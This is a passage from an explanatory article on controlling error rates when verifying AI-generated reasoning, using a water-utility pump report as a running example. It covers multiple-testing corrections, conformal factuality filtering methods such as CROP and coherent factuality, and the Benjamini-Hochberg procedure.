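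The error rate for an action should therefore cover the conclusion behind it and every claim that conclusion rests on. A per-claim rate of 2% would make refilling and restarting look equally safe. A per-output rate of 14.9% would stop the utility from refilling the tank because of possible errors about the valve, even though those errors don't affect refilling. Trivial claims elsewhere in the report don't change the risk, because the conclusion doesn't rest on them.

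### Does the number of tests matter?

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether someone who runs many tests should use a stricter threshold for each. Rubin (2021), in *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing*, argues that it depends on how the tests lead to a conclusion ("alpha" is the error level of a test), and distinguishes three cases:

- In *individual testing*, one test decides one claim. Rubin's example is a study of 20 colours of jelly bean that finds a link between green ones and acne. The claim about green jelly beans rests on a single test, so the other 19 give no reason to adjust its threshold.
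- In *disjunction testing*, one positive result is enough for a joint claim, such as "jelly beans of one or more colours cause acne". Twenty tests give 20 chances to reach this claim by mistake, so each needs a stricter threshold.
- In *conjunction testing*, every test must be positive before the researcher draws the joint conclusion. No adjustment is necessary.

The crew that decides on each fitting separately is doing individual testing. The utility would be doing disjunction testing if it closed a site whenever the verifier accepted at least one of 20 claims of contamination. Restarting the pump only if the verifier accepts all eight claims is conjunction testing.

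Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections*, criticises researchers who tighten their thresholds as if they were testing a joint claim but then draw only separate conclusions. With three independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 14.3%, and bringing it back to 5% means testing each at about 1.7%. Rubin objects that the 14.3% does not apply to any one of the three conclusions, while the stricter threshold makes each test more likely to miss a real effect. This agrees with the loss function for the fittings, since a stricter threshold would leave more bad fittings in place for no good reason.

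The argument seems weaker when separate conclusions share a consequence. Suppose the verifier deletes the steps it rejects from the flushing procedure and the control program runs the rest. If three steps are false and each independently has a 5% chance of passing the verifier, the program runs at least one of them 14.3% of the time. Nobody has drawn a joint conclusion from the steps, but one false step is enough to flood the street. Since the loss is the same however many false steps run, the utility should control the per-output error rate and use stricter thresholds.

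If the program instead runs only when the verifier accepts all 12 steps, each test can use the full 5%, because a flawed procedure gets through only if every false step in it passes. The error level of this conjunction test is the chance that the verifier accepts a report, given that the report is flawed. The pump calculation, where risk grew with the number of claims, measured a different probability. Its 14.9% is the expected share of accepted reports that are flawed.

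Both can hold, for example, in the following case. Suppose there are 1,000 pump reports in which each of the eight claims has a 15.5% chance of being wrong in its own right, and a verifier accepts 10% of false claims and 90% of sound ones. About 2% of accepted claims are then false, as before.

| | Reports | Verifier accepts all eight claims |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false claim | 740 | 20 |
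| All claims sound | 260 | 112 |

The verifier accepts under 3% of the flawed reports in full, well below its 10% error level. But about 15% of the reports it accepts in full (20 of 132) are flawed. Longer reports are more likely to contain an error, and a conjunction test doesn't correct for that.

### Whose costs?

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland holds that the harm errors cause should decide whether and how to adjust for multiple tests. In *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* (2019), Greenland and Hofman argue that every method that produces a conclusion or decision has a built-in loss function, usually unstated. The Bonferroni correction divides the error level by the number of tests. They argue that it makes sense only if real effects are rare, false positives do vastly more harm than false negatives, and everyone affected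 can accept missing nearly all the real effects. They also think it unwise never to adjust, and expect this to be very misleading in large exploratory searches. In *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking* (2021), Greenland likewise treats lower cut-offs as a crude fix for unreliable research, and considers it unjustifiable to reject such adjustments in all cases or to insist on them in all cases.

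Greenland and Hofman recommend asking who gains and loses from a proposed adjustment. For the utility, a single figure for c may hide a disagreement. A supplier that earns a fee for each accepted report would prefer a lenient threshold, while people living beside the water main would suffer much of the harm from a flood.

Viviano and colleagues build such incentives into a model of drug approval, and the model also applies to a supplier of AI reports. Suppose the supplier earns a fee f for each accepted claim, and a report with m claims costs it K to produce. If every claim is worthless and each is accepted with probability t, the supplier's expected profit is mtf − K. To make worthless reports unprofitable, the utility must set t at or below K/(mf).

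If the cost K of a report is the same however many claims it contains, the threshold has to be divided by the number of claims, m, which is the Bonferroni correction. If K grows in proportion to m, no adjustment is necessary. Drug trials fall in between, so a level of 5% for one hypothesis becomes 3.2% for two and 2.6% for three, and never falls below 1.4%. Adding a claim to a report costs the supplier of an AI system almost nothing, so K is probably close to fixed.

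Which error rate to limit also depends on how the supplier is paid. If the supplier earns a single fee whenever the verifier accepts at least one claim, the same argument limits the chance of at least one false acceptance, which is the per-output error rate.

### When false alarms cost more

All three loss functions are zero when the verifier accepts nothing, so they assign no harm to waiting. That is roughly right for a restart that can wait for a technician. But when a report warns that the chlorine supply has failed and residents should boil their water, flagging a sound claim for review next week does more harm than accepting a false one. If a justified warning does 9 units of good and a needless one does 1 unit of harm, the limit on q is 9/(9 + 1) = 90%, and the utility should issue the warning even if it is probably wrong.

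False alarms can also do more harm than missed errors early in screening, when later checks will catch false leads but nobody looks again at discarded ones, or when reviewers are scarce and flags on sound claims use up their time.

Some loss functions count both kinds of mistake. *Power-enhanced multiple decision functions controlling family-wise error and false discovery rates* (2009) adds a separate loss for the number of missed discoveries. *Recent developments towards optimality in multiple hypothesis testing* lists several combined losses, including one that adds the FDR to the corresponding rate for hypotheses not rejected. Here, that second rate would be the expected share of flagged claims that are sound.

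Counting both missed faults and false alarms can change which verifier looks best. At the rates measured in the physics test described earlier, Fable 5 would miss 13.5 faults and raise 2 false alarms in 100 traces, half of them faulty. Deepseek-v4flash would miss 1.5 faults and raise 46 false alarms in the same traces. Sending every trace to a person would miss no faults and raise 50 false alarms, assuming the person catches every fault.

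If a missed fault is less than about 3.6 times as harmful as a false alarm, Fable 5 has the lowest expected loss. Above that ratio, sending everything to a person has the lowest expected loss. Deepseek-v4flash catches nearly every fault, but on these figures it is never the best choice because it saves the reviewers so little work.

### Harmless errors, second supports and reversible actions

The risks of 5.9% and 14.9% are based on the assumption that any false supporting claim makes the action wrong, which is often too pessimistic. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how steps connect in the written reasoning of large reasoning models and found that 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. Another 6.0% contributed to a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

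The large unconnected share is a good reason to count errors only in the supporting set. About seven in ten errors in that set spoiled the answer. If the same were true of the pump report, each claim would have a 1.4% risk of a harmful error instead of 2%, and the risk of a restart would fall from 14.9% to 10.7%, still just above the limit. However, the seven-in-ten figure comes from one collection of traces and may not apply to pump reports.

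Whether an error does harm depends partly on the kind of reasoning. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* that the effect of small errors can stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially with the number of steps. The effect stays under control only if each stage of the reasoning is stable, meaning that a small change in its input produces only a limited change in its output. A two-centimetre error in a tank reading makes no difference to C5 if the level is a metre below the safe mark, but it reverses the conclusion if the level is one centimetre above the mark.

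The share of correct answers that come from flawed reasoning also varies widely between studies. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 traces from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model. The paper counted reasoning as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on a quality scale, so the figures also depend on that cut-off.

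Such errors don't matter if the utility depends only on the outcome of this one action, but they do if the reasoning will be used again. An engineer who reopens the right valve after a wrong diagnosis may file the diagnosis, and a colleague may use it as a premise in next month's report. The same problem can arise when training a model. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a system that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected reasoning traces. When the researchers chose the preferred traces by their final answers alone, 19.8% had reached a correct answer through a flawed step. When they used a process reward model to guide the choice, the figure fell to 10.7%.

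A claim may also have a second support. Suppose a worker has looked into the tank and seen that the level is low. C5 then loses its basis only if both the sensor and the worker are wrong. If each has a 2% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.04%, and the risk of refilling falls from 5.9% to 4.0%. If the worker copied the sensor's display, the second support barely lowers the risk.

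The dependency graph needs a way to show such alternatives, since its arrows normally mean that a claim needs all of its premises. If the verifier accepts C5 when either support passes a test at the 5% level, it is using disjunction testing. When both supports are false and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 9.75%. The second support lowers the risk when both pass, but it raises the chance of a false acceptance when only one has to pass.

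If the utility can undo an action, c is smaller. Suppose an operator watching the restart has an even chance of noticing a mistake in time, and noticing it reduces the harm from 9 to 1. The expected harm of a mistake is then 5, so the limit on q rises to 1/6, or 16.7%, and a restart with a 14.9% risk becomes worthwhile.

The utility can also pay a technician for a further check on whether a restart is right. If the check is certain to be correct, the expected gain is 0.85 minus the technician's fee, because the utility then restarts only when it should. Refilling is already worthwhile without a check, so checking it is worth at most 0.53, the expected loss the check prevents. The utility should therefore spend more on checking the restart than the refill.

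### Why not use the probability of error directly?

For a single decision, with probabilities it can trust, the utility does not seem to need an error rate. The acting rule depends on the probability that this particular action is wrong, so a Bayesian might suggest taking that probability from the verifier and comparing it with b/(b + c). Viviano and colleagues note that several researchers justify the FDR in a similar way, because controlling a version of it amounts to rejecting the null hypotheses that are improbable enough given the data. They see this reasoning mainly as an argument for Bayesian methods in general, because it applies even to a single hypothesis.

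But a verifier's probabilities are often miscalibrated, meaning that claims it gives a 2% chance of being false turn out false more or less often than that. Small errors compound across the claims in a supporting set. If the true figure is 5%, the risk of refilling the tank is 14.3% instead of 5.9%, which is enough to turn refilling from a good decision into a bad one. The risk of a restart is 33.7% instead of 14.9%.

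The utility also needs a standing policy for thousands of reports, one that an outsider can audit. An auditor can count how many of 500 accepted reports were flawed, but nobody can confirm from a single report that its risk was 6%. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes a drug-approval process that uses both approaches. The regulator fixes a tolerance for false approvals in advance and approves a drug once the product of the e-values from its trials reaches one divided by that tolerance. The developer uses its own Bayesian beliefs to decide whether another trial is worth the cost. The regulator's error bound holds even if those beliefs are wrong.

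The utility could also combine probabilities with audited rates. It could collect past claims that the verifier scored near 2%, count how many were false, and correct the scores before using them in the acting rule. Greenland and Hofman favour combining the two in this way, and note that by 1950 theorists had shown that the two schools reach the same optimal decisions once the loss function is explicit.

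A standing policy also doesn't have to fix the loss function in advance. Xu and colleagues prove that, with procedures of the kind they describe, a researcher can choose it after seeing the results, for example by switching from the FDR to the per-output error rate when few enough claims are accepted.

Whatever the policy, the audit has to count accepted recommendations rather than individual claims. To check restarts, the auditor should count how many of the restart recommendations that the verifier accepted have a false claim anywhere in their supporting sets.

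## Keeping every false claim out of an output

If one wrong valve number can flood a street, the utility needs a limit on the per-output error rate. It might, for example, allow at most 10% of procedures to reach the control program with a false step. Since 2024, researchers have met such limits mainly by deleting the claims with the worst scores, using labelled past outputs to work out how much to delete.

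### Setting the threshold from past outputs

The basic procedure comes from Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. A language model splits an answer into claims, and a verifier scores each one. The scores here measure confidence instead of risk, so a claim passes if it scores at or above the threshold. Given n past outputs with labelled claims and a target error rate a, the procedure has four steps:

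1. For each past output, find the *safe threshold*, which is the lowest threshold at which every claim that passes is true.
2. Sort the n safe thresholds from smallest to largest.
3. Take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In the new output, keep the claims that score at or above this value and delete the rest.

Suppose a past pump report has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.40, and the claims at 0.72 and 0.40 are false. Its safe threshold is just above 0.72. This threshold keeps two true claims but removes the true claim at 0.60, because any threshold low enough to keep that claim would also keep the false one at 0.72. With 19 past reports and a target of 10%, the utility uses the 18th smallest of the 19 safe thresholds, since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18.

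The new report has a safe threshold too, although nobody knows it, because nobody has labelled the report. If it is no higher than the chosen threshold, every claim that passes is true. A false claim can therefore get through only if the new report's safe threshold is higher than the 18th smallest of the past ones, which would put it 19th or 20th when all 20 are ranked together. Under exchangeability, the new report is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so the probability of a false claim getting through is at most 2/20, or 10%. In general,

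P(every kept claim is true) ≥ ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − a.

The ranking argument assumes that no two scores are equal, so Mohri and Hashimoto add a tiny random number to each score. As with other conformal methods, the guarantee holds even with a poor verifier, but fewer claims pass. The method also needs enough past reports to be useful. If n is below 1/a − 1, the position in step 3 exceeds n and the method can only return an empty report. A 10% target therefore requires at least nine past reports, and a 1% target requires at least 99.

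Mohri and Hashimoto tested the procedure on GPT-4's answers to 50 requests for biographies, 50 questions from Google searches and 50 competition mathematics problems. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' earlier labels. The best practical way they found to score claims was to ask GPT-4 the same question five more times and count how often each claim reappeared. With this score, the share of biographies without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and about half of the claims remained. On the search questions, the share of error-free answers rose by about 15 percentage points, and the procedure removed a quarter of the claims. On the mathematics problems, the share rose by a similar amount, but the procedure removed only about a tenth of the claims.

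The error rates closely matched their targets when averaged over 1,000 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test halves. Error rates for single splits had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which is unsurprising with only 25 outputs in each half.

### Keeping a claim only with its premises

Filtering claims one at a time works for a biography, where a wrong birthplace doesn't affect the list of books, but it can ruin an argument, where claims depend on one another. Suppose a verifier gives the claims in the pump report the risk scores below, with higher scores for claims more likely to be wrong, and the utility accepts scores up to 0.20.

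| Claim | Rests on | Risk score | Filtered singly | Filtered with premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: Pressure fell at 02:10 | plant records | 0.05 | kept | kept |
| C2: Valve A closed at 02:05 | plant records | 0.30 | cut | cut |
| C3: The tank sensor reads correctly | plant records | 0.10 | kept | kept |
| C4: The valve caused the fall | C1, C2 | 0.08 | kept | cut |
| C5: The tank is below its safe level | C3 | 0.12 | kept | kept |
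| C6: Reopen valve A | C4 | 0.15 | kept | cut |
| C7: Refill the tank | C5 | 0.11 | kept | kept |
| C8: Restart the pump at 06:00 | C6, C7 | 0.40 | cut | cut |

After single filtering, the report still lists the valve as the cause but doesn't include the claim that it closed. Every remaining claim may be true, but an engineer can't check C4 from them.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from a problem about points on a straight line. The model derived two expressions for the slope and then set them equal. Single filtering deleted the second expression but kept the step that began by setting "these" equal.

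They therefore propose a stricter standard, *coherent factuality*. An ordered list of claims meets it if a reader can deduce each claim from earlier claims, the question and accepted background knowledge. They do not formally define "deduce" because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. Annotators therefore have to judge whether each claim follows.

To meet this standard, a language model first draws a *deducibility graph*, a dependency graph whose arrows show which claims are enough to establish which others. For each possible threshold, the method drops the claims with risk scores above it, then goes through the rest in order and drops any claim with a missing premise. In the pump report, it drops C4 because C2 is missing, then drops C6 because C4 is missing. It keeps the entire tank branch, and every remaining claim still has all its premises.

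An output with m claims yields at most m + 1 different subsets in this way, including the empty one. For each past output, annotators find the lowest threshold at which the subset is not coherent, so every lower threshold gives a coherent subset. The method then ranks these thresholds across past outputs as before, and the same proof applies.

The guarantee holds even if the graph is bad, as long as the annotators judge the subsets themselves. If a missing arrow leaves C4 in a subset without C2, they mark that subset as a failure and the calibration accounts for it. But judging every subset is laborious, and Rubin-Toles and colleagues also used labels that take less work. For these, annotators judge only whether each claim would be true if its premises in the graph were true, so a missing arrow can go unnoticed.

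On competition problems from the MATH dataset, the method was calibrated with the labels that took less work to produce and tested against direct judgements of the subsets. The error rates stayed within the theoretical bounds. The method kept about 80% of the claims at a 10% error rate and nearly 90% at 15%. On FELM, a set of reasoning problems posed in words, the error rates were close to the targets, but only the easier labels were available.

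Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried doing without the graph or using it differently:

- Single filtering missed the targets for coherent outputs on MATH, and on FELM it missed them at every level. Its calibration labels treat each claim on its own, so nothing in its guarantee promises coherence.
- Single filtering followed by a clean-up of claims without premises gave coherent outputs but cut too much. The threshold was already strict enough before the clean-up, so the error rate fell below the target and true claims were lost for nothing.
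- A simple chain, in which each claim depends on the one before it, kept fewer claims than the real graph on MATH at most targets. It did better on FELM, where the reasoning is probably closer to a straight line.

GPT-4o drew good graphs. Its first ten all met the formal conditions and differed from hand-drawn graphs by an average of 1.8 edits. Only four of the first ten graphs by Llama-3.1-70B met the conditions, and the average difference was 10.7 edits. But GPT-4o had trouble with longer outputs, where a graph would seem to matter most. Its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained cycles, since the facts of a life mostly don't follow from one another.

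A coherent subset of claims is also a better starting point for further work. When GPT answered the question again with no earlier working, 28% of its answers contained an error. At a 5% target, the error rate was 26% when GPT was given the claims that survived single filtering and 10% when it was given the coherent subset. At a 15% target, the rates were 19% with single filtering and 14% with the coherent subset.

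### Keeping the opening run of steps

A simpler way to keep premises with their conclusions is to cut the reasoning at one point and keep what comes before it. Premises appear earlier in the text than the claims that rest on them, so the kept part includes every premise its claims need. Cheung and colleagues use this idea in CROP (Conformal Reasoning Output Prefixes), which keeps every step before the first one whose risk score exceeds a threshold. The rest goes to a person or another model for review or repair.

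No graph is necessary, and the only label that matters for calibration is the position of the first error. The disadvantage is that one doubtful early step removes everything after it. At a threshold of 0.20, CROP would keep only C1 from the pump report, because C2 scores 0.30, and would lose a tank branch that has nothing to do with C2. (In practice, the utility would calibrate each method separately, and CROP would probably get a looser threshold.)

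The loss for a trace is 1 if the kept run contains an error and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only lengthen the run, and an error that has entered the run stays in it. The loss is therefore *monotone*, which means that as the threshold rises it can change from 0 to 1 but never back. From a fixed list of thresholds, CROP selects the largest one that satisfies

(1 + number of past traces that fail) / (n + 1) ≤ a,

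where n is again the number of past traces. If no threshold satisfies it, CROP keeps nothing.

With 199 past traces and a 5% target, the condition allows nine failures, because (1 + 9)/200 = 5%. Each trace has a lowest failing threshold, at which an error first enters the run. If the new trace also fails at the selected threshold, at most ten of the 200 traces fail there, so the new trace's lowest failing threshold must be among the ten lowest. Under exchangeability, this has a probability of at most 10/200, or 5%. This is the Mohri and Hashimoto rule counted from the other end. Their rule would take the 190th of 199 safe thresholds, which also leaves nine past outputs that fail.

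The proof would not hold if a failing trace could become sound again at a looser threshold, because counting failures at one threshold would then no longer show where the new trace ranks.

Cheung and colleagues tested CROP on six datasets of labelled reasoning: Arithmetic, GSM8K, ProcessBench, Math-Shepherd, PRMBench and PRM800K. Each has between 1,319 and 10,000 traces, labelled by people, programs or other models. CROP kept the longest runs of steps when its score used a process reward model. However, the score that best separated good steps from bad ones did not always keep the most steps. On GSM8K and ProcessBench, adding features to the process reward model improved its ranking of steps but shortened the runs. A ranking measure treats all steps alike, whereas a false alarm at step two makes CROP discard the rest of the trace. A buyer planning to use this method should therefore compare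 verifiers by how many steps they keep at the chosen error rate.

The natural alternative is to accept or reject each trace as a whole. The researchers calibrated both methods to a 5% error rate and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

| Dataset | Method | Steps kept | Average distance from the ideal cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Whole trace | 95.8% | 4.5% of steps |
| Arithmetic | CROP | 97.2% | 2.3% of steps |
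| GSM8K | Whole trace | 77.9% | 15.9% of steps |
| GSM8K | CROP | 81.6% | 11.7% of steps |

The ideal cut falls just before the first error, or at the end of the trace if there are no errors. CROP did slightly better on both datasets, but on GSM8K the 95% confidence intervals for steps kept overlap (81.6 ± 4.3 against 77.9 ± 2.0). Across three error targets and both datasets, CROP cut closer to the ideal point in four of six comparisons and tied in one. Most of these traces had no errors and could be accepted whole without loss, so cutting had limited room to help.

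The second test was whether the kept steps help a model solve the problem. Four small models received each question in four forms: alone, with the full trace, with the full trace only if the whole-trace check had accepted it, and with the opening steps that CROP kept. Accuracy with CROP's steps was 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points higher than with the best alternative in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and about 1 point lower in the other three. Two of those three involved Llama, and a Llama model had also written the original traces. Cheung and colleagues suggest that Llama may repeat its earlier mistakes when it sees its own working.

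The next comparison covers traces that contained an error and reached a wrong answer. The table gives CROP's accuracy minus that of each of two alternatives, in percentage points.

| Where the kept run ended | Against the question alone | Against the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ideal cut | +5.7 | +21.9 |
| At the ideal cut | +5.9 | +20.3 |
| Past the first error | −20.1 | −1.4 |

Stopping the reasoning too early made little difference, but including the error was much worse than giving the model no reasoning at all. This supports using a per-output error rate here, because the model builds on everything it receives and one error is enough to mislead it.

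### A 5% target when few outputs are flawed

Cheung and colleagues left out a seventh set of traces, about Boolean logic, because it couldn't distinguish good verifiers from bad ones. Only 1.8% of its traces contained an error. With a 5% target, CROP kept every step of every trace, and 1.7% of the kept traces contained an error. This result shows a weakness in the guarantee. The error rate is calculated over all outputs, including those that were sound to begin with, so if fewer than 5% of outputs are flawed, a method can meet a 5% target by letting every flawed output through unchanged.

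For single filtering, Mohri and Hashimoto's ranking proof also shows that the error rate is at least a − 1/(n + 1). This lower limit doesn't rule out a method that does nothing, because it assumes that every output contains an error, as Rubin-Toles and colleagues point out. In reality the error rate can't exceed the share of outputs that were flawed before filtering.

The weakness is milder when more outputs are flawed, but it remains. In Arithmetic and GSM8K together, 402 of 2,819 traces (14.3%) contained an error, so a method could meet a 5% error rate over all traces while letting an error through in 35% of the flawed ones. That is probably too many, judging by the repair figures. Compared with starting from the question alone, starting from the kept steps of a flawed trace gained about 5.8 points when those steps were clean and lost 20.1 when they weren't. By the acting rule, q ≤ b/(b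 + c), using the kept steps from flawed traces is worthwhile only if at most 5.8/25.9, or 22%, of these runs of steps contain the error. Starting from the steps CROP kept still beat starting from the question alone in all eight combinations, presumably because most traces were sound and their steps helped.

The utility can avoid the problem by counting only flawed outputs. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on past outputs that contain at least one false claim, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of those would fail. The limit then applies to flawed outputs, whatever their share of the total, and a sound output can't fail. This method requires more labelling, because a 10% limit needs at least nine flawed outputs, and if 1.8% of outputs are flawed, the utility would have to check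 about 500 to find them.

### One threshold for every kind of question

A single threshold can meet its target on average but miss it for some kinds of question. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) measured this on long answers in eight categories by Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The target was for 80% of filtered answers to have no false claims. With a single threshold, 85.6% of answers about inventions had no false claims, but only 73.3% of answers about landmarks did.

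To fix this, they adjust the threshold to the prompt. They use part of the labelled data to train a small neural network that predicts, from a numerical summary of the prompt, how strict the threshold should be. They then divide every risk score by this prediction and use the remaining data to calibrate one threshold for the adjusted scores. The proof still holds because the network is fixed before calibration, so the adjusted score can be treated like any other score.

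| | One threshold | Adjusted to the prompt | Separate threshold per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free answers about inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Error-free answers about landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 80.1% |
| Average gap from 80%, all eight categories | 3.6 points | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |

Separate thresholds came closest and provide a guarantee for each category, but someone has to define the categories and label enough outputs in each. Adjusting to the prompt doesn't require defined categories, but it provides no guarantee for any particular category.

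Adjusting the thresholds barely changes how many correct claims the filter deletes. To reach 80% error-free answers, it deleted 82.2% of correct claims with one threshold and 82.0% with adjusted thresholds. Both methods use the same underlying scores, so the adjustment only moves deletions from easy categories to hard ones.

### Better scores from several verifiers

To keep more claims at the same error rate, the utility needs scores that separate true claims from false ones more sharply. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask three language models how likely each claim is to be true and average the answers, with weights chosen so that few false claims pass while most true ones still do. Combining models helps because each catches false claims that others miss. On medical questions, the false claims that different models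 caught overlapped little.

Noh and colleagues also change the filtering rule. They sort the claims from most to least likely to be true, multiply the probabilities down the list, and stop before the product falls below the threshold. If the probabilities are right and the claims are independent, the product is the chance that all the claims kept so far are true.

The rule makes a large difference for long outputs. Suppose a report has 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being true. A filter that accepts any claim above 95% would keep all 20, and the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. A filter that instead requires the product of the probabilities to be at least 0.90 would keep only five, since 0.98⁵ is 0.904 and 0.98⁶ is 0.886. The probabilities are never exactly right, so the method still sets the product threshold from past outputs, separately for each group of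 questions.

On the medical questions, with a 10% error target, this method kept 50% of claims, against 2% for the basic single filter. On biographies it kept 25%, against 1%. Part of the gain came from better scores alone, since the share of claims kept rose when the researchers replaced one model with a plain average of three, and rose again when they chose the weights. The separate thresholds also corrected an imbalance in error rates. With a 20% target, the basic filter left errors in 27% of the medical answers with the highest risk of false claims, while the new method left errors in 20%.

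Even so, half of the claims in the medical answers had to be removed, although most of the claims in the paper's example answer are true. Limiting the chance that a long output contains any false claim means removing many of its claims, including true ones.

### Filtered answers are often incomplete

The share of claims kept is a poor measure of whether an answer is still useful. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, the problem asks for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 wrongly took i⁻²⁵ to be i instead of −i, and answered 3i. The filter removed the false claims and kept the working for i⁵ and i⁴⁵, which left the reader with two true statements but no answer to the problem.

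Such cases are common. At a 10% error target, Rubin-Toles and colleagues found the correct final answer in 64% of their error-free outputs, the same share as for single filtering. When Wang and colleagues applied the method that keeps claims with their premises to general-knowledge questions, it kept 17% of claims on average and none for a large number of questions. Conclusions are especially likely to be removed, since they come last and rest on the most premises. A pump report without C8 may contain no errors, but the operator still doesn't know whether to restart the pump.

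Mohri and Hashimoto have GPT-4 rewrite the surviving claims as connected text, which is easier to read. The guarantee covers the rewritten text only if GPT-4 neither adds nor removes claims. Asking a model to fill the gaps left by the deleted claims would bring back the risk of false claims.

Wang and colleagues intervene while the model is still writing. Their system builds the dependency graph one claim at a time and scores the whole graph after each addition. If the score passes the calibrated threshold, the system stops and returns the graph from before the last addition. Most of the score comes from a small neural network, and a fixed penalty for each claim is meant to ensure that the score never falls as the graph grows. If it could fall, the score might pass the threshold and later drop back below it, and the proof would fail for the same reason it does when the loss isn't monotone.

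Stopping early still returns a short graph. With a 10% target, it contained 35% of the claims on MATH, 27% on GSM8K and 25% on the general-knowledge questions. The advantage is that the model can rethink from the point where the risk became too high. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the model changed 70% of its originally correct answers to wrong ones after filtering of the finished output, compared with 16% after stopping during generation. It corrected 12% of its wrong answers with filtering and 43% with stopping. The reference answers for these counts came from randomised rethinking, so the figures are probably less precise than they look.

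Wang and colleagues also offer the reverse guarantee, that the output has at least a 90% probability of containing every true claim. In their tests, outputs with this guarantee contained an average of about 0.5 false claims. The guarantee would suit a list of possible faults where leaving out a real fault does more harm than including a false one.

### Choosing among whole answers

Another way to avoid fragments is to keep the answers intact and choose among them. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, draw 20 complete answers to each question. They score each answer by multiplying the scores of its claims, discard the answers that fall below a threshold, and return one of the rest at random. They also give declining to answer a fixed weight, here 10%, so a safe option remains even when every answer falls below the threshold.

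For one question, let w be the share of the sampled answers that pass and contain an error, and s the share that pass at all. The probability of returning a flawed answer is then

0.9w / (0.1 + 0.9s).

This loss is not monotone. Suppose ten of the 20 answers pass and two of them are flawed. The probability is 0.09/0.55, or 16%. If a stricter threshold removes five sound answers and neither of the flawed ones, the probability rises to 0.09/0.325, or 28%. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore replace the loss at each threshold with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. The replacement is monotone and never lower than the original loss, so the usual proof still applies. In their experiments, this change made the method only slightly stricter than necessary.

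Calibration takes more labelling, because each past question needs labels for 20 answers instead of one. The researchers had GPT-5.4 do the labelling. The guarantee is exact only when the system chooses among a fixed number of sampled answers. If the system samples from the model in some other way, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of samples grows.

On 500 MATH problems, single filtering very often produced incomplete answers once the target was for at least 60% of outputs to be error-free. Choosing among whole answers worked better. As the target became stricter, a larger share of the answers this method gave were complete and correct, because it stopped answering the hard questions but still answered the easy ones.

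The new method did less well on biographies. Single filtering scored higher when refusals were included, because the language model acting as judge rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal. The biographies that the new method returned were also slightly less likely to be entirely true than the non-empty ones from single filtering. Both methods still met the same target over all requests, because refusals count as error-free.

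## Allowing a set share of false claims

If one error in a medical answer would do real harm, it makes sense to remove half the answer so that the rest very probably contains no error. An engineer who wants a list of places to dig for leaks, by contrast, can accept a few dry holes if most of the places she digs have a leak. She can therefore let more claims through and limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the average share of accepted claims that are false. The usual method comes from the 1995 paper by Benjamini and Hochberg that introduced the FDR.

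### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Suppose an AI system claims that ten places in the water network are leaking. A verifier scores each claim, and the utility turns the scores into p-values by ranking them against 999 past leak claims known to be false. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.001. With m claims and a target FDR of a, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
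2. Compare the p-value in position k with the limit a × k/m.
3. Find the last position where the p-value is at or below its limit, and accept every claim up to that position.

The table shows the ten claims with a target of 10%. The last two columns are for the e-value version, explained below.

| Claim | p-value | BH limit | e-value | e-BH limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.01 | 512 | 100 |
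| B | 0.004 | 0.02 | 512 | 50 |
| C | 0.012 | 0.03 | 512 | 33.3 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.04 | 14.2 | 25 |
| E | 0.047 | 0.05 | 14.2 | 20 |
| F | 0.078 | 0.06 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| G | 0.095 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 14.3 |
| H | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 12.5 |
| I | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 11.1 |
| J | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |

BH accepts A to E. Claim D's p-value exceeds its limit, but BH still accepts D because E, further down the list, meets its own limit. The Bonferroni correction, which would keep the per-output error rate at or below 10%, compares every p-value with 0.01 and accepts only A and B. Testing each claim at 10% with no correction would accept A to G.

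The limits come from an estimate of the share of accepted claims that are false. If the utility accepts every claim with a p-value up to t, it should expect at most m × t false claims to pass. Dividing that number by the number of claims that pass gives the estimate. At E's p-value the estimate is 10 × 0.047/5, or 9.4%. At G's it is 10 × 0.095/7, or 13.6%, which is over the target. BH accepts every claim down to the last one on the list where the estimate is at or below 10%.

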